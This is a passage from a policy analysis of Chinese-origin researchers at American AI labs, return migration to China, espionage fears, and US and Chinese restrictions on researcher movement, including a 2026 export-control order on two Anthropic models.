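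Other well-known figures cover immigrants from all countries. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to a Georgetown University count cited by Just Security. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the country's AI-related doctorates, according to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025). EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, make up only 4.3 percent of the country's AI workforce. That figure is low partly because it covers everyone who works in AI, not just leading researchers, and because it leaves out immigrants who have other visas or green cards (permanent residence) or have become citizens.

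### Who could be barred and who might leave

Legal status matters much more than birthplace or education for a government that wants to keep people away from a model. American export rules restrict what a company may show to a "foreign person", meaning anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a person with refugee status or asylum. Under these rules, someone born in Shanghai who has a green card can keep working, while a colleague with the same degrees and an H-1B visa may need a licence. The rules go by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become Canadian counts as Canadian.

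The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from its newest models used this category of foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Outsiders could not tell whom it affected. In a report carried by the British broadcaster LBC, Reuters identified three prominent Anthropic employees born abroad, none in China, but could not determine their citizenship.

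No lab publishes the legal status of its staff, so the number who could be barred can only be guessed. If half of the 72 GPT-5 contributors with Chinese degrees are now citizens or permanent residents, a bar on Chinese nationals under the present rules would remove at most 36 people, or 7 percent of the contributors. On the same assumption, it would remove 11 of the 44 people on Meta's list, or 25 percent. A law written in a crisis could also bar green-card holders.

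Legal status is a poor guide to who might leave. An American citizen with elderly parents in Beijing may go, while a visa holder with children at school in California may do everything possible to stay. Work also matters. In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Chinese student at Princeton who was considering a job at ByteDance said that the frontier of AI was now open to people in China too. Other researchers told Metz and Tan that they were afraid to travel abroad in case American officials did not let them back in. That fear may keep people in the country for now, but it makes a long career there less attractive.

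Politics can also lead researchers to leave a lab without leaving the country. In 2025 Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google, another American company, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. He believed most of his colleagues disagreed with such statements.

### Would losing them stop the work?

Some people from China hold very senior jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new lab in July 2025. Zhao graduated from Tsinghua and had worked on the original ChatGPT at OpenAI. The published summary of the leaked Meta list puts 70 percent of the team in research and 20 percent at level eight or above on the company's scale, but it does not show how many people in either group come from China.

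The table shows the estimated loss of headcount at a large lab, based on the earlier model of 270 researchers and engineers, 31 of them senior. One case uses the GPT-5 share and the other uses the leaked Meta share. Both assume that every American lab loses the same share of its people, and of its senior people, at once. Both are harsher than a bar under the present rules, because they remove everyone with a Chinese degree or everyone "from China", whatever their status.

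| Share lost | Left in a large lab (senior) | Middle-case teams per large lab | Middle-case teams in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 (31) | 2 | 11 |
| 15% | 230 (26) | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 135 (15) | 1 | 5 |

So even if half the staff left, there would in theory be enough people for five teams of 93 that could repeat a known recipe.

Averages don't show the risk to small groups. In the middle case, a team has four senior people to handle the main training run and the cluster. If each has a 15 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, the team has a 48 percent chance of losing at least one and almost no chance of losing all four. If each has a 50 percent chance of leaving, those figures rise to 94 percent and 6 percent.

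Departures are unlikely to be independent, though, because researchers recruit former classmates and colleagues and often move together. More than a dozen OpenAI employees joined Meta's AI unit within two months in 2025. According to Metz and Tan, new hires in that unit hear a joke that they need to know two languages, Mandarin and Hack, the company's programming language. If the people who run a lab's cluster all know one another from the same university, a crisis could lead all of them to leave within a week, and the lab would have no one to run the cluster even though it had lost few of its staff overall.

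My guess is that losses would thin many teams at most labs and remove whole functions at a few. Data on the origin and legal status of infrastructure engineers, who are hard to replace, would do the most to improve this estimate. Studies of researchers from China are weakest on these engineers. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. Of the 87 still there, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors. Just over half of the 41 work for seven large technology companies, including Apple and Tesla as well as Google and Meta. Perhaps few of the 100 have worked on a frontier training run.

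### The espionage argument

Some American officials and executives would accept losing researchers from China because they fear that those researchers will pass secrets to Beijing. The clearest case at a large AI developer is Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing confidential files while he was secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Such information may be more useful for a breakout than a research idea, because so little of it appears in papers.

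Other cases fit the argument less well. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on closer investigation. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly planting a recording device at the company's headquarters. He is a Saudi national with a green card, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Neither a ban on Chinese staff nor the export rules on foreign persons would have affected him.

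Outsiders can obtain a lab's technology without help from an employee. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. American security agencies also accuse Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a rival's model (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

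Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of 100 researchers, accepts that nobody knows how many people are spying. But he told Nikkei Asia that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of American AI research, and that it is very hard to imagine thefts that could match that contribution.

I find this a convincing case against excluding these researchers in normal times, but a weaker one in a breakout. Sheehan's fraction is close to the share of leading researchers who come from China, so it measures the number of contributors more than the value of each contribution. One theft of the best American model could save China a whole training run, however much Chinese researchers had contributed to American labs over the previous decade. But a person of any nationality could steal the model if they had the right access, so guarding it would do more good than sorting staff by origin.

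American labs have started to hire for counterintelligence. Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA (*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, Constantin, 2026).

### A weakness or a strength?

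Executives at AI companies have begun to see their foreign staff as a political weakness, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). The June order showed that a letter from one government department could, within hours, cut off a lab's engineers from the models they had built. China's leading labs do not appear to depend on American researchers in a way that Washington could similarly exploit.

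ITIF sees the same dependence as a strength. It calls the competition for researchers largely zero-sum, because every Chinese-born researcher who works in the United States is one fewer for China. Noahpinion, an economics blog, warns that driving these researchers out could waste America's lead. It also argues that China would be more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the United States were comfortably ahead. If so, keeping these researchers might also help bring about a treaty.

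How much China loses from their absence depends on the kind of breakout. China already has enough people for about 11 middle-case teams to repeat a known recipe, and another 50 engineers would change little. If the goal is to go beyond the frontier, even a few people who had chosen experiments at OpenAI or Google could matter a great deal, because that is the experience Chinese labs have least of.

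The United States keeps this advantage only while these researchers stay and are allowed to work. A blanket ban on Chinese nationals would remove them from American teams and give them a strong reason to take a job in Beijing or Shenzhen. The US government could reduce the damage by limiting restrictions to model weights and the most sensitive systems, and by offering early permanent residence to people it wants to keep.

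## How many researchers return to China, and who they are

Some researchers from China already leave American labs and universities for jobs at home, and a crisis could add to their number. Reports of this return migration (the move back to China of people who studied or worked abroad) often mix up three groups:

- students who take all their degrees in China and never leave
- graduates who go abroad for a further degree and then come back
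- experienced staff who leave an American employer for a Chinese one

Experienced staff matter most for a breakout because some of them have worked on a frontier training run. They are probably also the smallest group.

### Most of the change comes from people who never left

The Economist looked at Chinese authors at NeurIPS who had earned a graduate degree abroad. In 2019, 12 percent of them had returned to China, and by 2025, 28 percent had. Over the same period, the share of all Chinese-origin authors who stayed or worked in China rose from about a third to 68 percent.

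These figures give a rough size for each group if we assume that everyone who took all their degrees in China still works there. If s is that group's share, then s + 0.28 × (1 − s) = 0.68 for 2025, so s is about 0.56. The same calculation for 2019 gives 0.24.

| Out of 100 Chinese-origin authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Never left China | 24 | 56 |
| Took a degree abroad and returned | 9 | 12 |
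| Working outside China | 67 | 32 |

So returnees explain only about 3 points of the 35-point rise, even though their return rate more than doubled. Far fewer people went abroad. The estimate fits another of the magazine's findings, that about three-fifths of Chinese graduates in the 2025 sample continued their studies in China. Many of these authors are still students, though, and some may leave later.

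The 28 percent figure covers everyone at the 2025 conference with a foreign graduate degree, whether they finished it last year or 15 years ago, so it doesn't show how many of this year's graduates will go home. A doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around them return, but that is one person's impression.

National totals are even less useful for estimating how many AI researchers return, because they cover every subject and few of the students will train an AI model. In 2025, 570,600 Chinese students went abroad and 535,600 came back, according to education ministry figures reported by 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

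### Established researchers mostly stay in America

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individual researchers over time, which none of the conference snapshots does. They took 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions from MacroPolo's 2019 sample and looked up where each one worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had moved to other countries.

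Ten departures in six years is fewer than two a year. Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent from sampling error alone. The sample also leaves out anyone who took an American degree and returned to China before 2019, and it ends before the moves of 2026.

Of the ten who left, two founded start-ups, two took leading positions at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities. At least half therefore went into academia, where they may never use a large computing cluster.

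### Stanford's count of returning scientists

A much larger study shows a steep rise in returns, but in other sciences. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarises a working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou. They collected more than 600,000 papers that 1.2 million scholars published between 2003 and 2022 in leading journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and in some general science journals. They guessed each scientist's ethnicity from the name, and counted a return when an ethnically Chinese scientist's address changed from a foreign institution to one in China.

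By this method, 31 scientists returned in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. The more successful half of Chinese scientists in America also became about 3 percentage points more likely to return, relative to the other half. Chemistry accounts for almost all of that shift.

Part of the 45-fold rise may come from the method. It counts researchers as returnees only after they publish in one of these journals from a Chinese address, and that became much easier. The share of papers with an author in China rose from about 4 percent to 27 percent over the period. The name test can also count someone born in California who had never lived in China as a returnee.

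The centre's brief gives a better figure for how many people leave the United States. In the early 2000s, more than 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the country five years later. For more recent graduates, that share had fallen to about 83 percent by 2023. The share leaving has roughly doubled, from under 10 percent to about 17 percent.

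### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart at the Hoover Institution have come closest to compiling a career history of a whole frontier team. They published *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) in April 2025 and an update in June 2026. Both versions use OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that records the institutions each author has listed.

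| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers covered | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Of the internationally mobile authors in the update, 70.3 percent ended up in China. Thirteen had spent at least five years in the United States, and most of them also returned. Length of stay did not predict who returned, though 13 people are too few to be sure. The 80 with American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations.

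These percentages leave out 85 authors, 24 percent of the total, whose affiliations are unknown. The home-grown share would be 65 percent if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41 percent if all had worked abroad. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent. In the first study, the ten authors who had a profile but no listed institution averaged only 4.4 publications, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. Young researchers at a company that recruits mainly in China have probably had little time to work elsewhere. But OpenAlex can easily miss a master's degree abroad that led to no publication.

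Wrong matches may be a bigger problem than missing ones. The first study's list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. The catalogue probably merged some DeepSeek engineers with other people of the same name, though a few may have worked in medicine. Such mistakes would make the team look more international and more cited than it is.

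The records of the 31 people on every paper are also inconsistent. They show 14 people with no foreign affiliation in 2025 but only ten in 2026. These should be the same people, because anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five. A change in the catalogue seems more likely than four of them gaining a foreign post within a year.

The 70.3 percent is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because everyone in the sample has written a paper with DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The sample leaves out people such as a Tsinghua graduate who went to Google and stayed there, so a high figure was almost guaranteed.

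The study shows that DeepSeek needed little American lab experience. In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had spent only one year in the United States. One author was linked to Google and one to Intel, but none to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1 held a foreign degree. A Chinese team repeating a known training method could therefore probably do so without returnees.

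### Senior returnees

The best-known returnees hold much more senior jobs than a typical DeepSeek author. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic research in Seed, its AI model team. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him chief AI scientist, Nikkei Asia reported. He is not the Yao Shunyu who moved from Anthropic to Google, though a database could easily confuse the two.

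Yang Zhilin returned to China earlier. He studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Facebook's AI laboratory and Google Brain. According to 凤凰网, when his doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going home, the executive suggested that Yang work for Apple in Beijing. In 2023 Yang founded Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3. Investors valued the company at $35 billion in the summer of 2026. Yang is one of the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, so a 10 percent loss of researchers can include the founder of a frontier lab.

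Press counts from 2026 give the impression of many more such moves. ChinaTechNews' *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), a repost of a *New York Post* article, counts departures since 2024. Nearly half of those in the latest year were in biotechnology and medicine. The list includes Charles Lieber, an American chemist from Harvard, so it doesn't count only returnees. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) covers several fields in the first half of the year. Neither list compares the number of people who left with the number who stayed, and neither is very informative about AI labs.

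Headhunters in Beijing have tried to recruit Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. It is unclear how many accepted.

### Why people go back

Pay is still a strong reason for most people to stay in America. Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at big Chinese technology companies, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). The gap has narrowed at the very top, where the best-paid AI specialists in China now get 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

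China's national recruitment programme, the Qiming Plan, also offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), research grants and help with housing. Shenzhen gives eligible founders up to 1 million yuan. These sums would tempt a new professor more than an engineer at OpenAI. *China in Transition*, published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, notes that researchers are also drawn by cultural identity, social status and a wish to take part in the country's development.

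Suspicion of Chinese researchers in the United States also encourages them to return. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. Engineers also described customs officers searching their phones and laptops. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its ties to China. Uncertain visas make it harder to plan a career, and Lee adds that many Chinese employees hit a "bamboo ceiling" when they seek promotion.

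Family often decides whether a researcher returns. One who had studied at MIT while living apart from his wife joined Zhipu, another leading Chinese model developer, and said on a podcast that he had come back for her. Opportunity matters more than it did ten years ago, because people can now do frontier work in either country. But some returnees told The Economist that America still has the stronger research environment, and complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms. Those in universities face more bureaucracy and political control, and some lose their foreign collaborators.

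These accounts explain individual choices, but they don't show which reason matters most. The 87 people who stayed lived through the same visa delays, investigations and travel bans as the ten who left, and many presumably have parents in China too. Ranking the reasons would require asking both groups the same questions.

### Movement towards the United States

A Carnegie ratio compares the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with the number of American-origin researchers in China, so it does not measure how many Chinese researchers return home. Several news reports nevertheless used it to describe moves between the countries in 2025. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China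 struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) uses much the same wording.

IANS also reports that Damien Ma, the lead author, said the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen in three years. His own data seem to contradict this. About 38 percent of Chinese-origin authors worked in the United States in 2022, but at most 31 percent could have done so in 2025, when 69 percent worked in China. Ma may have meant the Chinese-origin share of the American workforce, but that share was roughly 35 percent in The Economist's 2025 sample, close to the 38 percent of 2022.

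The United States keeps most of the people it trains. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, calls this a "capture effect" and stresses that many stay through their most productive years. In the 2025 data, seven DeepSeek authors had moved from China to the United States and stayed. Another six had moved back and forth, and four of those were last recorded in the United States.

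Counts of experienced staff who leave Chinese labs for American ones are hard to find. Some researchers change employers without changing countries, which complicates any count. For example, engineers at ByteDance's offices in San Jose and Seattle work for a Chinese company under American law.

### How retention and returns can both be high

The number of researchers returning to China can rise even while most settled researchers stay in the United States, because most returnees leave soon after their degrees. Suppose 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers have settled in the United States, and 500 Chinese students finish doctorates there each year. At Sheehan and Zhuang's rate, about 17 of the settled researchers return each year. If 17 percent of the new graduates also return, they add 85. If the number of graduates doubled and the same share returned, they would add 170.

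The field has grown faster than that. China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website, has 164 researchers in its 2015 cohort and 1,480 in its 2025 cohort. The Economist's 28 percent is also higher than the example's 17 percent partly because it covers people who studied in any foreign country, not only the United States.

According to the same website, a substantial number of the students in older groups who went abroad have returned to China, while many in the younger groups are still in postdoctoral posts or first jobs and have not yet decided whether to return. If they follow the older groups, American retention will be lower in five years than it is now, even without a crisis.

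### What an experienced returnee brings

Lee worries most about tacit knowledge, "for example, identifying the most useful research questions". Someone who worked on the research knows the failures that published reports leave out, how large a test had to be to give a meaningful result, and which warning signs the team learned to ignore. They also know who was good at what, so they can pick a team faster.

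The time a returnee could save depends on the kind of breakout. An open project with 10,000 H100s might, for example, prepare for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP beyond the frontier by testing 30 ideas, one after another, in pilots a hundredth of that size. At the chip speed Meta achieved for Llama 3, each pilot would take about three days and the whole series 87 days. A returnee who knew that half the ideas had already failed at an American lab would save the project about six weeks. A project using a known recipe would have few such tests to skip, and DeepSeek's record suggests that a returnee would save it little time.

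The skill also spreads to colleagues. In the Stanford data, the quality of local scientists' work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 percent in the year they first worked with a returnee and by about 15 percent three years later. These scientists all already had co-authors outside China, so contact with foreigners in general is unlikely to explain the gain. AI researchers may learn from one another faster, because they change jobs often. ChinaTechNews reported that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in about a year and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, some to work on infrastructure and data engineering. What Wu's team learns at ByteDance can therefore reach a rival within months.

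In normal times, few such people move to China. If the roughly 72 GPT-5 contributors with Chinese degrees left at the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about one a year would go to China, and five labs like OpenAI would lose about six a year in total. Headhunters may have raised that number since. Tighter borders would lower it. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, said in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that "what stops moving is the tacit layer," and expects mid-career engineers to lose more mobility than famous researchers and founders.

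A returnee's knowledge also goes out of date. Yang left before American labs had built today's models, so what he learned there would be little help in matching them. The most useful recruit for a government planning to go beyond the frontier is someone who left an American lab within the past year or so and made decisions about its largest training runs.

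## How the two governments already restrict researchers

Since 2020 both governments have made it harder for AI researchers to move between countries. The United States mainly restricts who may enter the country and who may work with certain technology there, while China mainly restricts who may leave. Both have published some of their rules, but reporters have learned of China's strictest measures only from anonymous sources.

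### American limits on entry

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research. It applies to anyone who has worked, studied or done research at a Chinese institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It also covers people with funding from such an institution. Undergraduates, green-card holders and spouses of American citizens are exempt. The proclamation has no end date, and the Biden administration kept it.

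The State Department has not published a list of the institutions, so an applicant may not learn that a former university is on it until a consulate refuses the visa. The department can also revoke existing visas, and had revoked more than 1,000 by September 2020.

These refusals take years to affect American labs. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will not be ready for a full-time job until 2031. The proclamation would therefore have little effect on a breakout attempt this year, but if a cap lasted ten years, it would leave the United States with fewer AI researchers.

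Foreign graduates who want to stay in the United States usually need a work visa, most often the H-1B. In September 2025 the president ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition. The immigration service later said the fee does not apply to people already in the country who switch from a student visa. A lab can therefore hire a new Stanford graduate on a student visa without paying the fee, but must pay it to hire an engineer living in Beijing or London. Large labs can easily afford $100,000, while a start-up or university may give up on the hire.

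A federal judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025 against a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, which appealed. Other suits went ahead in California and Massachusetts. The president set the fee for 12 months, until September 2026, with the option of extending it, so it may have expired by the time a reader includes it in an estimate. Since early 2026, a separate change to the H-1B lottery has helped employers that pay well by giving the best-paid jobs up to four entries each instead of one.

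### How the deemed-export rule works

Export rules can restrict researchers who are already in the country. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is exporting it to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the system, has read "release" narrowly. In 2016 it explained that a brief look at an item does not necessarily count, and neither does access that someone could have but has not used, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

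Chip makers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under the rule for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how they screen and train staff. When a foreign employee needs controlled technology, the employer applies for a licence for that person and encloses a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might leak abroad. The employee can't do the controlled work until officials decide. Citizens of some partner countries can use certain technology without a licence, but Just Security points out that no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. At the upper estimate above, 36 of the people credited on GPT-5 would need a licence, so OpenAI would have to file 36 applications.

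Most work at an AI lab currently needs no licence. The Biden administration issued a control on model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. A lab can still break the rules by accident if a powerful internal model gives a foreign employee an answer that is itself controlled technology. This is most likely when a lab tests whether a model can help build weapons.

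Just Security recommends that labs record employees' queries to internal models and the models' responses. It also recommends basing background checks on employees' access, with light screening for most staff and the strictest for the few who could copy the weights. California law hinders the stricter checks. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone must disclose what the investigation covers and let the person request a copy of the report, which defeats the purpose of an investigation into spying.

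### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had extra safeguards. Mythos had some of the safeguards removed, and only selected partners could use it.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, too little time to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

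It was the first American export control on specific AI models, as Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, noted. Accounts of the reason differ:

- Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
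- Amazon researchers had found a possible jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive discussed it with officials that Friday, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).
- One unnamed person told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.
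- David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the weakness or to withdraw the model, The State of AI reports.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. People close to the matter told The Irish Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved its launch.

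Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Organisations on an approved list could use Mythos again, and so could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

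### What the order did to research work

Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access to Mythos for two weeks and to Fable for 18 days. The order could also apply to staff at its offices in allied countries such as Canada and Britain, DW reported. Affected researchers could still use older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so those who relied on AI for coding or analysis could keep working with a weaker tool.

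Researchers studying the new models themselves had no substitute for them. These researchers probably included some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak, and security experts expected the fix to take weeks. If so, the order slowed the fix that would have allowed Lutnick to lift it.

The order also confused employees. Managers first told them that the problem was access by foreign companies, then that someone had found a serious weakness in the models. Six days after the letter, Anthropic's roughly 3,000 employees still had few answers and described being in a "holding pattern", according to *Anthropic Employees Accuse Trump Administration of Targeting Them* (2026), longform.social's repost of a *New York Times* extract. These accounts describe the mood at the company but don't give how many experiments or working days it lost.

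A similar order in the middle of a frontier training run would probably do more damage. If the foreign engineers who keep the cluster working were absent for 18 days, they would miss more than half of a well-managed 30-day run on 10,000 chips. The June order named two finished models, so the department would have to name a model still in training to have this effect.

Enforcing such an order inside a lab would also be difficult. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned employers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign staff can reach a controlled model without logging in to it, because coding tools and AI agents send it requests automatically. A lab would have to trace all these routes or turn the model off, as Anthropic did.

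### What other labs wanted

Rival labs feared they would be next. According to The State of AI, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leadership in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. He added that OpenAI was still trying to work out what the order meant for everyone else.

Officials had already suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but objections from the industry kept the idea out of an executive order that the president signed in early June. In a memorandum about a week before Lutnick's letter, the president instead told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by vetting staff. Vetting is much better for the labs than a ban, because engineers who pass can keep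 working.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying the same rule to every lab could make developing frontier models illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. This probably overstates the effect. Green-card holders are exempt, the department can grant licences, and a large lab could lose many people and still have enough to staff a training team.

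### How lawyers judged the order

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. BIS can impose the requirement by writing privately to one company, without first publishing a rule.

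Lawyers found problems with both. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. BIS had said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export as long as the user does not receive the technology or source code. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

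The department could answer that giving users access to a model amounts to giving away the technology, because they can copy the model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay is sceptical, because the regulations do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

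These objections are much weaker for people who train models. Users of Fable never see its weights, but a training engineer may handle them every day. The essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, so an order that covered only weights would be easier to defend in court than the June order. It would also reach the people who matter most to a breakout.

Legal doubts did not delay the June order. The models had been offline for 11 days when an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The withdrawal did not settle the legal question, so the department could try a similar order again.

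### China's published exit rules

In July 2026, China's State Council, or cabinet, published rules on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on September 15. The rules let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export laws and may have endangered the country's industrial or technological security. Citizens who engage in illegal activities abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years, starting when they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

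The number of AI researchers this affects depends on how officials interpret the rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only from cases. For example, an engineer returning home to China from an American lab cannot be sure whether sharing something with colleagues there would be treated as an offence. Chong also pointed to reports of exit bans on foreigners, so an American passport may not help.

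### Travel approvals reported by unnamed sources

While the published rules cover people whom the authorities suspect of wrongdoing, a second set of restrictions applies to people because of their jobs. Some leading AI staff at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private companies have needed official approval to travel abroad since earlier in 2026, according to *怕都跑去美國？*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (黃, 2026). China had long placed similar limits on executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some top academics.

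By late September officials had also begun telling some AI and semiconductor executives that their spouses and children needed approval to travel, even for short trips. Those affected included founders of well-known start-ups, and the government reportedly planned to add more people to the list over time. It had not banned everyone on the list from travelling, and it was unclear whether the family rule applied to all of them.

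All of this comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and Newtalk is repeating Bloomberg's account. The report is plausible because the restrictions would extend an existing practice and several people described them. It gives no total, so the restrictions could affect a few dozen people or several thousand.

Including families would make the approvals much more effective. A researcher whose spouse and children must stay in Beijing is unlikely to remain in California after a conference. It would also make the job less attractive, because the researcher's children may need permission for a holiday or a summer course abroad.

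### The Manus case

In April 2026 the Chinese authorities also told Meta and the start-up Manus to undo Meta's purchase of Manus for about $2 billion. Manus, which is known for its AI agent, began in China and moved its base to Singapore before the sale. Meta has since begun separating Manus's operations and data systems from its own.

Buying a start-up is one of the fastest ways to acquire both its code and a team that already works well together. It is more valuable than hiring the same engineers one at a time, since much of what they know is how to work with one another. The case also shows founders that moving a company to Singapore does not put it beyond Beijing's reach. Bloomberg found no evidence that the dispute led directly to the travel restrictions on families.

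### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Whom it reaches | How fast it works | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 (US) | Chinese graduate students and visiting researchers with ties to certain institutions | Days for the traveller, years for the labs | Good students stay in China |
| H-1B fee (US) | Mainly new hires from abroad | Two days in 2025 | Small employers give up on foreign hires |
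| Deemed-export order (US) | Foreign persons, including a lab's current staff | 90 minutes in 2026 | The lab loses staff it needs, and some may leave for good |
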